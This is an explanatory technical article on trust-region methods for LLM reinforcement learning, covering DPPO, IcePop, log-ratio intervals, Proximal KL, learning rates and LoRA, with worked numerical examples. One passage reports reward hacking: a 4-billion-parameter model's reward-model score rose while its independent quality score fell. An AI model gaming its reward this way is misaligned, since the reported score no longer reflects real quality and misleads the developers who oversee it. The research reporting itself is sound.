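*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes clipping as a limit on a noisy one-sample proxy for the divergence. Suppose a policy's probabilities for tokens A, B and C move from (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) to (0.50, 0.10, 0.40), a total variation of 0.2. The one-sample estimate is half the distance between the sampled token's probability ratio and 1, which gives 0.33 for B and 0.5 for C. For A, which is sampled half the time, the ratio is 1, so the estimate is zero and the change does not trigger clipping.

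Qi and colleagues found that this bias slows learning. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, most clipped tokens had a probability below 0.15. In a similar run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the tokens clipped most often included numbers and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which help structure an argument. Removing both clipping limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made training considerably faster. When only the lower limit was removed, training started quickly but entropy then collapsed.

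### Two engines with the same weights

Developers usually generate responses with one program, the inference engine, and compute gradients with another, the training engine. Rounding and small implementation differences can give a token different probabilities in the two engines, even when the weights are identical. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.0010 in the inference engine and 0.0013 in the training engine. The ratio of the training probability to the inference probability is then 1.3 before any update, so if the token's advantage is positive, it contributes no gradient to PPO's clipped objective with an upper limit of 1.2. A gap of 0.0003 on a token with a probability of 0.9 would leave the ratio very close to 1.

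Long tool-using episodes make the problem worse because they contain more tokens over which small mismatches can add up. They also finish at very different times, because some wait for slow tools, and this makes asynchronous training on older responses more attractive. Tool output may also put unfamiliar text in the policy's context, where the policy probably samples more low-probability tokens, whose ratios vary most. The instabilities that Ivison and colleagues saw beyond 10 turns are consistent with this explanation.

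For many developers, the gap between the training and inference engines became more urgent than slow drift from the reference model, because it can make a run collapse within a few hundred updates. A reference penalty doesn't measure this gap, although it sometimes makes the collapse less severe.

### DPPO: limiting the probability moved

Qi and colleagues' replacement for clipping, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), makes three checks on each sampled token:

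1. Does the advantage push the token's ratio further from 1? If not, the gradient stays.
2. If so, how far has the next-token distribution moved from the one that generated the sample?
3. If that divergence exceeds a threshold $\delta$, the token's gradient becomes zero.

PPO already makes the first check, and *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) notes that DPPO changes only how it measures distance.

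Computing the divergence over a full vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version groups all tokens except the sampled one. Its total variation is then just

$$|\mu(y_t)-\pi(y_t)|$$

According to *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), DPPO limits the absolute shift in a token's probability, whereas PPO limits the relative shift. With $\delta=0.15$, DPPO allows the rare token's change in the table above and blocks further movement of the common one. But most of the large runs used $\delta=0.2$, which would allow the common token's fall from 0.99 to 0.80. A KL-based version with a threshold of 0.05 would block it.

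This simple version still uses only the sampled token. In the example where B and C exchanged probability, it gives zero whenever the sample is A. A second version tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately and would detect the change. The two versions performed about equally well in Qi and colleagues' tests.

To test stability, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with four updates per batch, on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should eventually solve them all. Methods without a trust region collapsed even at the very low learning rates common in this kind of training, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. DPPO failed when they measured the divergence from probabilities recomputed by the training engine instead of those recorded during generation, so the limit has to refer to the policy that produced the samples.

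Very few updates caused the instability. Qi and colleagues took an unstable method and blocked only the updates that lowered a token's probability in a poorly scored response when that probability had already fallen by more than 0.5. These were at most 0.5% of all updates, and blocking them kept training stable. Training was still unstable with a looser limit of 0.8.

In five larger experiments with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with a raised clipping bound and finished with higher scores. The evidence for it is empirical, though, because the theory requires much smaller steps. Qi and colleagues prove that the objective PPO and DPPO optimise can overstate the improvement in reward by at most

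$$2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$$

where $\xi$ is the largest possible reward, $T$ the maximum length and $D_{\max}$ the largest total variation at any position. For a reward of 1 and 1,000 tokens, keeping this error below 0.1 requires $D_{\max}$ to stay under about 0.0002. DPPO's threshold is several hundred times larger.

DPPO is a better trust region than clipping, but one of Qi and colleagues' runs suggests that it can't serve as an anchor. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against a learned reward model. Between steps 150 and 450, its reward rose from 51 to 70, while its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of response quality, fell below its step-150 level. They interpreted this as reward hacking and reported results from the earlier checkpoint.

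### IcePop and intervals on the log-ratio

IcePop, which GLM-5 uses, drops tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the training and inference engines. If the permitted ratio runs from 0.5 to 2, it drops a token with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.003 but keeps one with 0.90 and 0.88. This keeps unreliable samples out of the gradient. IcePop doesn't measure how far training has moved the policy, even since the last batch, so it complements clipping and doesn't limit the policy's distance from the reference model.

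Kimi K3 instead sets an interval on the log-ratio. On this scale, doubling and halving a probability are equally large changes, at +0.69 and −0.69, whereas PPO's limits of 0.8 and 1.2 correspond to −0.22 and +0.18. The log-ratio still measures relative change, so it shares clipping's bias. In the earlier table, the rare token's log-ratio is 4.61 and the common token's is −0.21, so an interval wide enough to let the rare token change freely would place almost no limit on the common one. The limit also resets with each new sampling policy, so total drift can keep growing.

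### Penalties towards a recent policy

A penalty can also replace clipping. Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that Moonshot AI described in January 2025, trained in rounds. In round $i$ the objective was

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the policy at the start of the round, which also generates the samples. This is the usual penalty with $\tau$ in place of β and a new reference every round, so the policy can move further from its starting point each time, as with the resets in the previous section.

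Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, separate the two roles that $\pi_i$ plays. In their method, Proximal KL, one older policy generates the responses and another, $\pi_k$, serves as the reference for a fixed number of updates. The method subtracts the drift at the current token and the next few from the advantage:

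$$\hat A_t^{\text{KL}}=\hat A-\beta\sum_{s=t}^{t+H-1}\text{clip}\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s)}{\pi_k(y_s)},\,-c,\,c\Big)$$

It then multiplies the result by the token's importance ratio. There is no PPO clipping, so every token keeps its gradient.

The window $H$ and the limit $c$ reduce noise but introduce bias. In the earlier PPO example, the response A, C, A has log-ratios of +0.470, −1.386 and +0.470, with β = 0.1. Without limits, the correction raises the first token's advantage by 0.045. With $c=0.5$, the correction lowers that advantage by 0.044, because the limit removes most of the credit for token C.

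Bai and colleagues prove that, with unlimited costs, a full window and unnormalised rewards, the expected update is zero only at the round's optimal policy, even if the responses come from a mixture of older policies. The proof assumes that those policies cover the relevant responses and that the network is flexible enough, and it doesn't automatically extend to the practical version. Proximal KL beat GRPO in all seven comparisons on stale samples, which used 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Its average score over eight mathematics benchmarks was up to 2.58 percentage points higher. On fresh samples the two methods were about equal, as expected if the benefit comes from handling stale data.

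Bai and colleagues state that the method allows cumulative movement away from the initial model. A developer could anchor the policy to the initial model by never refreshing $\pi_k$, but that would restore the ordinary penalty in the reward.

### Learning rate and low-rank adapters

The learning rate limits how fast the weights can move. The Adam optimiser typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate per update. At a rate of 0.000001, a weight can move by about 0.0003 in 300 updates and 0.003 in 3,000, so the limit loosens as the run gets longer. Lowering the rate to zero by the end of the run caps only the total weight change, and in Shenfeld and colleagues' image experiment the size of weight changes predicted forgetting poorly. A low rate can also limit learning. In Chen and colleagues' supervised runs, a rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the model never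 reached the same score on the new task, even with more epochs.

Rounding can make small updates look more selective than they are. A weight near 0.01 stored in the 16-bit format bfloat16 changes in steps of about 0.00006, so an update of 0.000001 is rounded away. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the apparent sparsity of reinforcement-learning updates to this effect. When they used 32-bit weights, the sparsity vanished and performance was the same.

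Low-rank adapters (LoRA) restrict the kind of change the weights can make. The developer freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W'=W+s\,BA$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 32 trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This rules out many changes to the weights but doesn't limit how large the permitted ones become. Even a rank-one change to the output layer can raise one token's logit by 10 across many contexts, multiplying its odds by about 22,000.

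One of Qi and colleagues' large experiments used rank-32 adapters on a 30-billion-parameter model, at ten times the learning rate of their full runs. With a method that had no trust region, the benchmark score, the response length and the gap between the engines still fluctuated noticeably, so updates still needed a limit even with the adapter. An adapter's practical advantage is that a developer can switch it off to measure the KL that training has accumulated or to recover a lost ability, though switching it off also removes the new skill.
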